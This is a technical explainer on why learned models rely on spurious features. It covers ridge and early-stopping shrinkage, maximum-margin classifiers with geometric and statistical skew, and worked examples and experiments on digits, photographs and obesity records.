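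The paper uses sign descent as an imperfect stand-in for Adam, a widely used neural network optimizer. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) finds that when Adam uses all the examples in every step, it tends toward linear classifiers whose largest weight is small. On one family of datasets, Adam with one example per step instead reaches the same classifier as gradient descent.

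### A penalty on nearly collinear weights

Now let the features disagree occasionally. Both have variance 1, their correlation is r, and the target equals the intended feature, so the true weights are (1, 0). With unlimited data, least squares finds these weights exactly. Ridge regression adds a penalty of L times the squared length of the weights to the mean squared error. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

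(1 + L)w₁ + r·w₂ = 1 and r·w₁ + (1 + L)w₂ = r,

and the spurious weight is

w₂ = L·r / ((1 + L)² − r²).

When the correlation is r = 0.99 and the penalty is L = 0.1, the spurious weight is about 0.43 and the intended weight is about 0.52. With the same penalty and r = 0.5, the spurious weight is only about 0.05.

The gap arises because, when the features are strongly correlated, the penalty shrinks the difference between the weights much more than their sum. Both should be 1, but the penalty reduces the sum to (1 + r)/(1 + r + L) and the difference to (1 − r)/(1 − r + L). At r = 0.99 the sum is still 0.95, but the difference falls to 0.09, so the two weights are nearly equal. The learner loses most of the information that separates the features because the data hardly vary in the direction that distinguishes them.

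Testing on new data with the same correlation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the mean squared error there is only 0.006, against a target variance of 1. If the features are uncorrelated at test time, the error rises to 0.41. Leaving out the spurious feature and keeping the penalty would give a weight of 0.91 on the intended feature and an error of 0.008 in both settings, which is slightly worse than before when the features are correlated and far better when they aren't.

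As the penalty L increases, the spurious weight rises until L = √(1 − r²), which is 0.14 for r = 0.99, and then falls as the penalty pushes both weights toward zero. The weights also depend on the features' scale. If the spurious feature is three times as large, with the same correlation and a penalty of 0.1, a change of one standard deviation in it moves the score by 0.75 instead of 0.43, while the same change in the intended feature moves the score by 0.23.

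Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. Let t be the step size times the number of steps, with steps small enough to treat t as continuous. From zero,

w₁ + w₂ = 1 − e^(−(1+r)t) and w₁ − w₂ = 1 − e^(−(1−r)t).

During training, the sum of the two weights converges at rate 1 + r and their difference at rate 1 − r. At r = 0.99, the sum is within 10% of its true value by t = 1.2, but the difference takes until t = 230. The spurious weight peaks at 0.48 around t = 2.7 and then declines slowly. At t = 10 it is still 0.45, close to the 0.43 that a ridge penalty of 1/10 gives. When the features are exactly collinear (r = 1), the rate for the difference is zero, so more training doesn't change it.

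In a direction where the data have variance s, early stopping at time t keeps a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the least-squares fit, and ridge with penalty L keeps s/(s + L). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, with t = 1/L and noisy targets, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights, whatever the features are. This bound applies to total error, so the spurious weights can differ by a larger factor. At r = 0.5 and t = 10, early stopping leaves a spurious weight of about 0.003, compared with 0.05 for ridge.

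### When a penalty helps

A penalty can also remove spurious weight. In the two-feature example, the low-variance direction contains the evidence that favors the intended feature, but in other data it may contain mostly noise. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study linear probes, which are regressions that predict some quantity from a neural network's internal activations. Ridge gives each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated directions along which they vary) a weight of

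covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on the total squared error. Chance alone gives an irrelevant direction a small covariance with the target, typically in proportion to its standard deviation. Unpenalized least squares then divides by the variance, so the quieter the direction, the larger its typical weight. A penalty stops the denominator from getting close to zero.

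Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. They took the activation along a probe's direction from a prompt about one person, put it into a prompt about another, and checked whether the predicted birth decade moved toward the first person's. The unpenalized probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The best ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1, though stronger penalties helped only up to a point. A direction trained directly to succeed at these swaps reduced it to 6.4.

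"Spurious" here describes a direction that predicts the target but that the network doesn't use, which differs from a feature the designer wants a score to ignore. The same formula applies to both. A penalty reduces reliance on low-variance directions, so it helps when the misleading evidence has low variance and hurts when low-variance evidence is needed to distinguish the intended feature from the spurious one.

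### The penalty that predicts best

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, extend the ridge calculation to inputs with many features and a limited number of noisy examples. Each input has a core part and a spurious part with d features each, and the target depends only on the core part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they keep it and replace the core part with one from an independent example. Their measure C is the covariance between the model's output on this hybrid and the original target. In a photograph of a boat, a truck would replace the boat while the blue background stayed. If the output still tends toward "boat", the background is responsible. In the two-feature example, C equals r·w₂, which is 0.43 at r = 0.99 and L = 0.1.

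Without a penalty, and with enough examples to determine the weights, the expected value of C over the label noise is zero. Least squares then returns the true weights plus an error that comes only from the noise, which is unrelated to the spurious part.

With a penalty λ, their main theorem says that for Gaussian data with many features and examples, C is close to the value

θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ.

Here θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of all the features, I is the identity matrix, and P keeps the spurious entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero. For two features, this reduces to r·w₂ with L replaced by τ. Since τ is always larger than λ, a finite sample behaves like unlimited data with a stronger penalty. With twice as many examples as features, τ is at most 2λ.

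Bombari and Mondelli also derive upper bounds on C that separate the effects of two properties of the data. The first is how much the spurious part still varies once the core part is known. A matrix called the Schur complement measures this, and for two features it is 1 − r², which is 0.02 at r = 0.99 and 0.75 at r = 0.5. The bound rises as this remaining variation shrinks. The second property is the largest variance of the spurious part in any one direction, which they use as a measure of how simple the spurious pattern is. The bound also rises with this variance. An upper bound can't show that C itself rises, but in their experiments on 10,000 images of boats and trucks, C increased as the variation in the backgrounds became more concentrated in a few directions.

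Tuning the penalty in the usual way increases C. As the penalty rises from zero, the error on new data from the same distribution first falls, because the penalty reduces the effect of label noise, and C rises over the same range. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the core features are uncorrelated with equal variances, and there are enough examples per feature, the penalty with the lowest test error lies where C is positive and still increasing. A designer who chooses the penalty by accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution will therefore choose one that puts weight on the spurious part. The spurious part does help prediction on that data, since a blue background helps to predict a boat as long as boats tend to appear on blue backgrounds.

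A model may also behave as if it had a penalty when no one has added one. In a random-features model, the inputs pass through a large number of fixed, random nonlinear units, and training sets only the weights on their outputs. Bombari and Mondelli prove that with many more units than examples, such a model gives nearly the same output on a new input as linear ridge regression with the penalty

λ' = (2d/n)·(μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p),

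where p is the number of units, μ₁ measures the linear part of their response and μ̃² the nonlinear part. Even at λ = 0, the first term remains. In their experiment with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, units with the common tanh response had an effective penalty of about 0.05 and learned the spurious correlation without any explicit penalty. Nearly linear units had an effective penalty of about 0.005, and C was close to zero.

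### When removing the spurious feature hurts

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that deleting a known spurious feature can increase the error even when the core features determine the target exactly and there is no noise. In their setting, the target is θ·z and the spurious feature is β·z, where z is the vector of core features. There are fewer examples than core features, and training picks the weight vector with the smallest norm that fits the examples.

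Their smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, a target of 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a spurious feature equal to z₁ + αz₂. The only training example is z = (1, 0), so the target is 2 and the spurious feature is 1. Without the spurious feature, the minimum-norm solution is (2, 0), which ignores z₂ because z₂ is 0 in the training example. With the spurious feature, the minimum-norm solution puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on the spurious feature, so the model predicts z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂. For any α between 0 and 4, this is closer to the target than 2z₁ whenever z₂ is not 0, so removing the spurious feature raises the error on those inputs.

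In general, the spurious feature gets the weight

ŵ = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ),

where Π projects onto the row space of the training data. For a single core feature with θ = 1 and β = a, this is the earlier a/(1 + a²). The weight depends only on directions that the training data cover, but its effect on the error comes from the other directions. There, the model without the spurious feature predicts nothing, while the full model predicts ŵβ·z. Let A be the average product of the uncovered parts of θ·z and β·z on the test data, and B the average square of the uncovered part of β·z. Using the spurious feature changes the squared error by ŵ²B − 2ŵA. It therefore helps when A has the same sign as ŵ and |ŵ| is less than 2|A|/B.

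Least squares can give weight to a spurious feature even when the data is balanced. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the spurious feature is 1 in both training examples, while the target is 1 in one and 0 in the other. The spurious feature does not predict the target on its own, yet it gets a weight of ⅓. Including it also raises the error on two test examples with the same pairs of spurious feature and target values as the training examples. Khani and Liang also prove that with balanced data, removing the spurious feature can help or hurt, depending on the core features.

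When there are several spurious features, deleting one shifts weight to the others. In another example, a core feature and two spurious features all equal 1 in training and the target is 2, so each gets a weight of ⅔. Deleting one spurious feature raises the other two weights to 1. A designer who finds and deletes only some of the spurious features makes the model more sensitive to the rest.

Khani and Liang found similar effects in small neural networks. One network predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. They trained it on 1,000 labelled examples, with and without that feature.

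| Group | Share of the data | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removal lowered overall accuracy by a point but raised it by almost 26 points for people wearing only earrings. Accuracy also rose for people wearing only lipstick, and fell for people wearing both or neither.

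The case for keeping the feature assumes that it remains the same function of the core features at test time. Moving the coin breaks this assumption, because reaching the coin no longer means reaching the right end. When Khani and Liang set the earrings feature to whichever value was worse for each photograph, the network that used it fell to 66.7% accuracy, while the other network stayed at 82.5%. They recovered most of the lost average accuracy without using the feature at test time. The full network labelled 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and a new network learned from those labels and the original ones without seeing the earrings feature. The new network reached 83.2% accuracy overall and 58.7% on people wearing only earrings.

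## Why maximum-margin classifiers use a spurious feature they do not need

When gradient descent minimizes logistic loss on linearly separable data, the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This classifier can rely mostly on a spurious feature even when the intended feature alone is enough to get every label right.

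### Why training on labels leads there

According to the theorem, the weights after t steps are ŵ·log t plus a remainder that grows at most as fast as log log t, where ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier. This holds for any starting weights and any step size below a limit that depends on the data and the loss. It also holds for other smooth losses whose slope decays exponentially.

This happens because examples with small margins change the weights much more than examples with large ones. At a large margin m, the slope of the logistic loss is about e^(−m), so the loss is about 150 times as steep for an example with a margin of 10 as for one with a margin of 15. Doubling the weights doubles both margins and raises the ratio to about 22,000. As training goes on, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. Each step then adds positive multiples of those examples (with the sign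 reversed for negative labels), until the starting weights and the early steps are negligible. The maximum-margin classifier is also a sum of positive multiples of its smallest-margin examples, called support vectors, and no other direction that separates the data has this property.

Many classifiers also add a constant b to the score. If b is the weight of a feature that always equals 1, gradient descent leads to the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², whereas the usual maximum-margin classifier minimizes only ‖w‖². The worked examples below are symmetric between the two classes, so b is zero either way.

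### Four points that cause no trouble

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers rely on spurious features in tasks that don't require them. Their running example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape is enough to determine the label, but a trained classifier may still use the background.

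The obvious toy version does not reproduce this. Let the intended feature equal the label, +1 or −1, and let the spurious feature be B times the label in a share p of the examples and −B times the label in the rest. All the data then sit on the four points (±1, ±B). For the positive class, the maximum-margin classifier must satisfy

w₁ + B·w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − B·w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0), which ignores the spurious feature.

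The maximum-margin classifier is the same whether p is 50% or 99.9%, because it depends on which points occur in the data and not on how often they occur. A single camel on grass has the same effect as many. The classifier changes only at p = 100%, when there are no minority points and the features become collinear. It is then (1, B)/(1 + B²), which divides the weight between the features as least squares does.

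So a spurious correlation, however strong, does not by itself make the maximum-margin classifier use the spurious feature. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that the classifier does use it on images of digits, so the four points must lack some property of real data.

### Five constraints on an easy task

To find out what was missing, Nagarajan and colleagues studied only tasks that should be easy. They set five constraints, each of which rules out a known, less interesting reason for failure.

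| Constraint | What it requires | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fully predictive intended features | A classifier that uses only these features makes no errors, in training or at test | The spurious feature supplies information that the intended ones lack |
| Stable intended features | Their distribution is the same in training and at test | The test examples are harder, such as camels that are partly hidden |
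| Conditional independence | Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is unrelated to the intended ones | The two kinds of feature fit together in a pattern that breaks at test time |
| Two-valued spurious feature | In training, it is a single number, either +B or −B | Many weak spurious features add up to a reliable one |
| Separate coordinates | The intended and spurious features reach the learner unmixed | The learner takes in the spurious feature along with the intended one |

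The third constraint excludes Khani and Liang's examples, in which the spurious feature is a function of the core features. Without the fourth constraint, the failure can be severe. Suppose there are 10,000 spurious features, each independently agreeing with the label a little over 55% of the time. Their sum almost certainly has the right sign on all 1,000 training examples. A proposition by Nagarajan and colleagues then implies that the vector of weights on the spurious features has at least five times the magnitude of the weight on an intended feature that equals the label. In a related experiment, they gave a neural network images of digits with an extra channel of faint pixels, each of which agreed with the label 55% or 60% of the time in training. When every pixel disagreed with the label at test time, accuracy fell to zero.

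Even in two dimensions, a maximum-margin classifier can use a spurious feature when one coordinate mixes it with the intended feature. Suppose the two inputs are the intended feature, which equals the label (±1), and the sum of that feature and a spurious value of ±0.5. The sum always has the same sign as the label, so the classifier uses both inputs, with weights of (0.8, 0.4). If the spurious value later becomes −3 on a positive example, the score is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, which is on the decision boundary.

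The constraints also exclude the two explanations most common at the time. One assumed that the intended features were noisy. The other assumed that the intended and spurious features both predicted the label perfectly, but that the spurious ones were simpler, for example because they needed only a straight boundary. In an easy task, the intended features also allow a straight boundary, and the spurious feature is wrong on every minority example.

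### Why the spurious feature is cheaper

In the four-point data, every example of a class is equally easy to classify by the intended feature. In real data, some cows look much more like cows than others, and a large group is likely to contain harder cases than a small one.

Suppose each example has two coordinates, the intended feature followed by the spurious feature, which has magnitude B = 2. In the positive class, the hardest majority example is (1, 2) and the hardest minority example is (9, −2). The negative class contains their mirror images, (−1, −2) and (−9, 2). The intended feature is fully predictive, and the weights (1, 0), which ignore the spurious feature, give the majority points a margin of 1 and the minority points a margin of 9.

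If the classifier uses only the intended feature, the majority points require a weight of 1, while the minority points require only 1/9. A spurious weight of ½ alone gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of −1. To raise the minority's margin to +1, the intended feature must contribute 2 on those points, which takes a weight of only 2/9. The resulting weights, about (0.22, 0.5), have a length of 0.55, compared with 1 for the weights (1, 0).

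The best solution is even shorter. The shortest vector that gives the majority point (1, 2) a margin of 1 is (0.2, 0.4), with a length of 0.45. It also gives the minority point a margin of 9 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.4 = 1, so it is the maximum-margin classifier for all four points. If the majority point's spurious value flips at test time, the point becomes (1, −2) and is misclassified, with a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The weights (1, 0) would classify it correctly, with a score of 1.

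The minority points are the only evidence in the data against the spurious feature, but deleting them would not change the classifier that training converges to. The spurious feature accounts for 80% of a majority point's score, the same share as it would if the two features were collinear.

Gradient descent learns to use the spurious feature even when it starts at the intended weights. At (2, 0), the majority points have a margin of 2 and the minority points a margin of 18. Under logistic loss, each majority point's contribution to the gradient is scaled by about 0.12, and each minority point's by about 0.00000002. Gradient descent therefore moves almost exactly in the direction (1, 2), raising the spurious weight twice as fast as the intended one, even though the model already classifies every point correctly.

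Holstege and colleagues give a general formula for how much each direction in the data adds to the squared length of the classifier's weight vector. The amount is v²/λ, where λ is the variance in that direction before whitening and v is the classifier's weight on that direction after whitening. For the same v, a direction with four times the variance therefore adds a quarter as much.

Other training methods favour weights that are small by a different measure of length, but this doesn't help much here. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the separating weights with the smallest sum of absolute values if its steps are small. In this example, those are again (0.2, 0.4). *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) attributes the outcome for the optimizer Adam to a small constant that stabilizes its steps. Adam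 tends to the same direction as gradient descent when the constant is fixed above zero, but without it Adam favours the weights whose largest entry is smallest. Here those are (⅓, ⅓), which give the flipped majority point a score of −⅓.

### Bounds on the spurious weight

Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference in cost between the groups a geometric skew. Let w_min be the shortest vector of weights on the intended features alone that gives every minority example a margin of at least 1, and let w_all be the shortest that does so for all the examples. The skew is strong when the ratio κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ is small. For easy tasks with B = 1, their Theorem 1 bounds the spurious weight. In its simplified form, it reads

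1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The lower bound generalizes the reasoning in the example. A spurious weight of 1/B together with the intended weights 2w_min gives every example a margin of at least 1, provided that w_min puts no majority example on the wrong side. The squared length of this combination is 1/B² + 4‖w_min‖², and the maximum-margin classifier can't be longer. If the spurious feature contributes at most B·w_sp to any margin, the intended features must supply the remaining 1 − B·w_sp on every example, and that takes a length of at least (1 − B·w_sp)‖w_all‖. Combining the two inequalities gives

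B·w_sp ≥ 1 − √(4κ² + 1/(B‖w_all‖)²).

The simplified form is looser in κ and leaves out the last term, which is small when B‖w_all‖ is large. A similar comparison on the majority group shows that a strong enough skew makes the spurious weight positive rather than negative.

The upper bound holds because a positive spurious weight subtracts B·w_sp from every minority margin. The weight vector on the intended features must make up for this, so its length is at least (1 + B·w_sp)‖w_min‖. The whole weight vector can't be longer than w_all, because w_all also separates the data. Therefore B·w_sp is at most 1/κ − 1.

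The simplified lower bound is informative when κ is small, and the upper bound is informative when κ is large. The lower bound is positive only if κ is less than ¼. At κ = 0.01, it guarantees a spurious weight of at least 0.8, while the upper bound of 99 is useless. At κ = 0.9, the upper bound limits the spurious weight to 0.11, and the lower bound is negative. Around κ = 0.3, neither bound is very informative.

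When B = 1, flipping the spurious feature lowers the margin of a majority example by 2w_sp, where w_sp is the weight on that feature. An example with a margin of 1 is therefore misclassified after the flip if w_sp is above ½, which the lower bound guarantees for κ below 1/16. For κ above ⅔, the upper bound guarantees that the flip does not change the classification of any training example.

The next table varies only the minority point's intended value in the worked example. It uses the sharper lower bound and a second upper bound from the full theorem, B‖w_all‖, which equals 2 here.

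| Minority point | κ | Maximum-margin weights | B·w_sp | Bounds on B·w_sp | Score of the flipped majority point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | exactly 0 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | 0.5 | (0.67, 0.17) | 0.33 | at most 1 | 0.33 |
| (3, −2) | 0.33 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.17 to 2 | 0 |
| (5, −2) | 0.2 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.36 to 2 | −0.33 |
| (9, −2) | 0.11 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.45 to 2 | −0.6 |

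The bounds are far from tight. Nagarajan and colleagues say they kept the proof simple and meant the theorem to show how the skew affects the spurious weight, not to predict its size.

### Why larger groups need longer vectors

The theorem does not explain why κ should be small in real data. In measurements on digits and photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the maximum-margin vector on the intended features gets longer as the number of training examples increases. The minority is a small part of the data, so it needs a shorter vector. They suspect that the length grows because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they do not derive this growth.

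Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, derive the skew from the shape of the data's distribution. In their model, the examples in each of the four groups scatter around a centre, with the same distribution of scatter in every group. The margin depends on the most extreme examples, so the skew depends on how far these move outward as a group gets larger. With Gaussian scatter, the largest of 10 draws is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9. With uniform scatter, the largest draw soon gets close to a fixed upper limit.

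The maximum-margin classifier provably converges to the one it would be without any minority group if the majority's extremes reach far enough beyond the minority's, by at least about twice the distance that the spurious feature shifts a group's centre. If the difference between the extremes becomes negligible compared with that shift, the classifier converges to the one that uses only the intended feature. Gaussian data can therefore lead the classifier to use the spurious feature, but uniform data do not. In a standard set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the strongest feature of a trained network had tails unlike those of a uniform distribution. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that it is the cause.

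More data can also remove the skew if there is a real gap between the classes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses a toy model in which the intended feature separates the classes with a true margin of 0.1. The minority group's margin is much larger in small samples, but it levels off at 0.1 as the sample grows and the minority comes to include examples as hard as any in the majority. For Gaussian features, *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019) proves that the maximum margin approaches a limit that can be calculated.

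A skew can come from noise features as well as from hard examples in the majority. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that noise features can make the minority easy to fit, even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples.

### Digits, photographs and obesity records

The cleanest test by Nagarajan and colleagues uses a linear maximum-margin classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They passed each MNIST image through 50,000 random nonlinear units, which made the two classes separable, and added one spurious feature with a value of ±100, about a tenth of the length of the vector of intended features. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the class in training, from half the time to always, and made it always disagree at test time. Test accuracy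 fell steadily as the training correlation rose, and did the same for two classes of photographs from CIFAR-10. Since these are maximum-margin classifiers, stopping training too early can't explain the result.

A second linear test used records of people's bodies and habits to predict whether their level of obesity was low or high. The spurious feature was whether they used public transport, which was hardly related to obesity in the full data. A maximum-margin classifier trained on the full data got every test case right, and its weight on the transport feature was only 0.8% of the weight vector's length. Nagarajan and colleagues then drew a biased sample, with 581 people for whom the transport feature matched the label and 10 for whom it didn't. When the classifier was trained on this sample, the weight rose to 12% of the vector's length. Accuracy was 99.5% on test cases where the feature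 matched the label and 57.2% where it didn't. The researchers also confirmed that the weight vector needed to fit the data using the other features got longer as the sample grew.

They then trained neural networks on altered photographs. In one task, they drew a line through each CIFAR-10 image, and the line's colour matched the image's class in half of the training images. The accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, dropped by about 10% or more when the colour no longer reliably indicated the class.

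In the cats-and-dogs task, colour was not correlated with class. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 99.9% of the training images bluish and the rest greenish, and made all the test images greenish. A ResNet's accuracy still dropped by about 20% or more. Their explanation is that each image consists of a blue and a green copy of the same picture. Adding the copies gives the original picture under either tint. Subtracting the green copy from the blue one gives the picture in a bluish image and its negative in a greenish one. A classifier that relies on this difference is right about nearly all the training images but tends to be wrong about the greenish ones. The difference therefore acts as a spurious feature, with about 20 greenish training images as its minority group. Accuracy dropped less when 10% of the training images were greenish.

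Another experiment dropped the requirement of separate coordinates. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class. When they made the line brighter at test time, accuracy dropped by at least 27%. When they erased the picture from that channel and left only the line, changes to the line no longer affected accuracy. This supports their explanation that the network had used the faint picture in the channel and could not separate it from the line.

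The experiments on networks are weaker evidence for the geometric skew than those on linear models. A network trained by gradient descent for a limited time may also rely on a spurious feature for other reasons, and the idea of a shortest weight vector does not directly apply to it. Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far a network's weights moved from their starting values. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this distance kept increasing with dataset size when the step size was fixed, but levelled off when the step size shrank during training.

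### What happens without a skew

The upper bound in Theorem 1 also implies that the spurious weight is exactly zero when the minority examples require as long a vector as the whole dataset, because κ is then 1. This happens, for instance, when every majority example has a minority counterpart with the same label and intended features, as in the four-point data. Copying the majority examples a hundred times in such a dataset makes the correlation much stronger but leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged.

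On such data, gradient descent that stops after a finite time can still leave some weight on the spurious feature if one group is more frequent, which Nagarajan and colleagues call a statistical skew. They prove that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent do not rely on the spurious feature in easy tasks with neither skew. They conclude that the two skews probably account for every failure of these classifiers on easy tasks.

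The conclusion does not extend to tasks that break the five constraints, or to neural networks. In one control experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues removed both skews by pairing every CIFAR-10 picture in a set with each of the ten line colours equally often. The ResNet they trained on this set was still not completely robust to changes in the line, and they suspect the cause is how networks learn features.

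## What gradient descent keeps from its early steps

On the four-point data, gradient descent on logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which ignores the spurious feature. But it converges so slowly that after any practical length of training, the classifier still puts some weight on that feature. This is the effect of statistical skew, which can be calculated exactly on this dataset.

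### The first step and the limit

As before, p is the share of majority examples and B is the size of the spurious feature. The exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the margin, is easier to work with than the logistic loss and almost equal to it at large margins.

When all the weights are zero, the loss has the same slope on every example. The first step therefore moves the weights along the average of label times features, which is 1 for the intended feature and (2p − 1)B for the spurious one. With B = 1, the spurious weight after one step is 80% of the intended weight at p = 0.9 and 98% at p = 0.99. At p = 0.5, the two groups cancel and the spurious weight stays at zero.

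After the first step, minority examples have smaller margins than majority examples, so each one has a steeper slope and pushes harder against the spurious weight. With intended weight w₁ and spurious weight w₂, the spurious weight changes at the rate

B·e^(−w₁)·(p·e^(−B·w₂) − (1 − p)·e^(B·w₂)).

This is zero when w₂ = ln(p/(1 − p))/(2B), and the spurious weight rises toward this limit without passing it. At the limit, the two groups contribute equally to the total loss. With p = 0.99, each minority example has 99 times the loss of a majority example, but majority examples are 99 times as common. For B = 1, the limit is about 1.1 at p = 0.9 and 2.3 at p = 0.99.

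The intended weight has no limit, because every example pushes it up. When B = 1, the margins of the two groups have simple formulas. Let t be the step size times the number of steps, with small steps. Then

w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2pt) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

| t | Intended, p = 0.9 | Spurious, p = 0.9 | Ratio | Intended, p = 0.99 | Spurious, p = 0.99 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
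| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.61 | 1.43 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 3.20 | 2.10 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 5.32 | 2.27 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 12.20 | 2.30 | 0.19 |

For large t, the intended weight grows like ln t while the spurious weight hardly changes, so the ratio of spurious to intended weight falls like 1/ln t. Halving the ratio therefore requires roughly squaring the training time. At p = 0.9, the ratio reaches 0.1 at about t = 98,000 and 0.05 at about t = 5.8 billion. The ratio can still be large when the loss is low. At p = 0.99 and t = 1,000, the average loss is below 0.001 and every training example is classified correctly, but the spurious weight is still 43% of the intended one.

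Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the effect to gradient descent picking up the spurious correlation in its first steps, after which the gradients are too small to undo this quickly. On the four-point data, later training never reduces the spurious weight, and the intended weight only outgrows it. Under squared error, by contrast, the spurious weight left by early stopping decays exponentially with more training, though slowly when the features are strongly correlated.

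With logistic loss, the initial slopes are half as large, and the majority margin satisfies m + e^m = 1 + 2pt. The spurious weight tends to the same limit, and the intended weight again grows like ln t.

### Bounds for other easy tasks

Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends this to any task that meets their five constraints, including tasks with many intended features. It assumes that the intended features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set, which rules out a geometric skew. Training starts from zero and uses exponential loss with very small steps. The theorem concerns the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the score to the contribution of the intended features. For large t and up to constant factors, this ratio is at least

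ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t

and at most

ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Soudry and colleagues had already shown that convergence could be this slow. The theorem adds the dependence on p. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and rise with p.

On the four-point data with B = 1, the exact ratio approaches half the upper bound, so the bound scales correctly with p. The lower bound is much weaker when the minority is rare. As p approaches 1, its numerator never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the true numerator grows without limit, reaching 2.3 at p = 0.99.

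### Which test examples go wrong

Weight on the spurious feature does not always cause errors. In the four-point data, a majority example whose spurious feature flips becomes identical to a minority training example, so the flip causes an error only while the classifier misclassifies the minority training examples. With B = 1, flips cause no errors after the first step, because the minority margin ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) is positive from then on.

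A larger spurious feature causes minority examples to be misclassified early in training. The first step gives them a margin proportional to 1 − (2p − 1)B², which is negative when (2p − 1)B² > 1. With B = 3, the margin stays negative until about t = 44 if p = 0.99. If p = 0.999, it stays negative until about t = 480, because there are only a tenth as many minority examples to correct the spurious weight.

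Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar condition for very wide neural networks, which behave much like linear models during training. Minority examples have a negative expected margin early in training if (2p − 1) times the strength of the spurious feature exceeds the strength of the intended feature. In the four-point data, these strengths are B² and 1. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a standard image network on photographs of birds and tracked its outputs for land birds on land backgrounds. The output for the background alone levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird alone.

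Once the classifier gets all the training examples right, flipping the sign of the spurious feature causes no errors on the four-point data, but a flipped value with a larger magnitude still can. With B = 1, p = 0.99 and t = 1,000, a positive example with a spurious value of −1 gets a score of about 3. With a value of −2.5, the score is about −0.4, so the example is misclassified. By t = 1,000,000, only values below about −5.3 cause an error.

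### Copying the majority group

To test for statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied majority examples, which adds no geometric skew. They took 30,000 handwritten digits and made two versions of each, one whose spurious feature agreed with the label and one whose spurious feature disagreed. The feature was an extra image channel whose pixels were either all off or all set to the same value. These 60,000 images had neither skew. They then copied the majority images until there were ten for every minority image, for a total of 330,000.

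The network trained on the larger set relied more on the extra channel. Its accuracy fell further when the researchers changed the channel's brightness or its correlation with the label. Both networks made the same number of passes through their data, so this one took 5.5 times as many training steps. In the linear calculation, extra steps reduce the relative spurious weight, so they are unlikely to explain the greater reliance on the channel.

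A version with CIFAR-10 photographs gave the same result. The researchers started from the control set described earlier, which pairs each of 5,000 pictures with all ten line colours. They then copied the images whose line colour matched the class until the set grew from 50,000 to 455,000 images and the ratio was again 10:1. The network trained on the larger set was less robust than the one trained on the control set.

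### Gradient starvation

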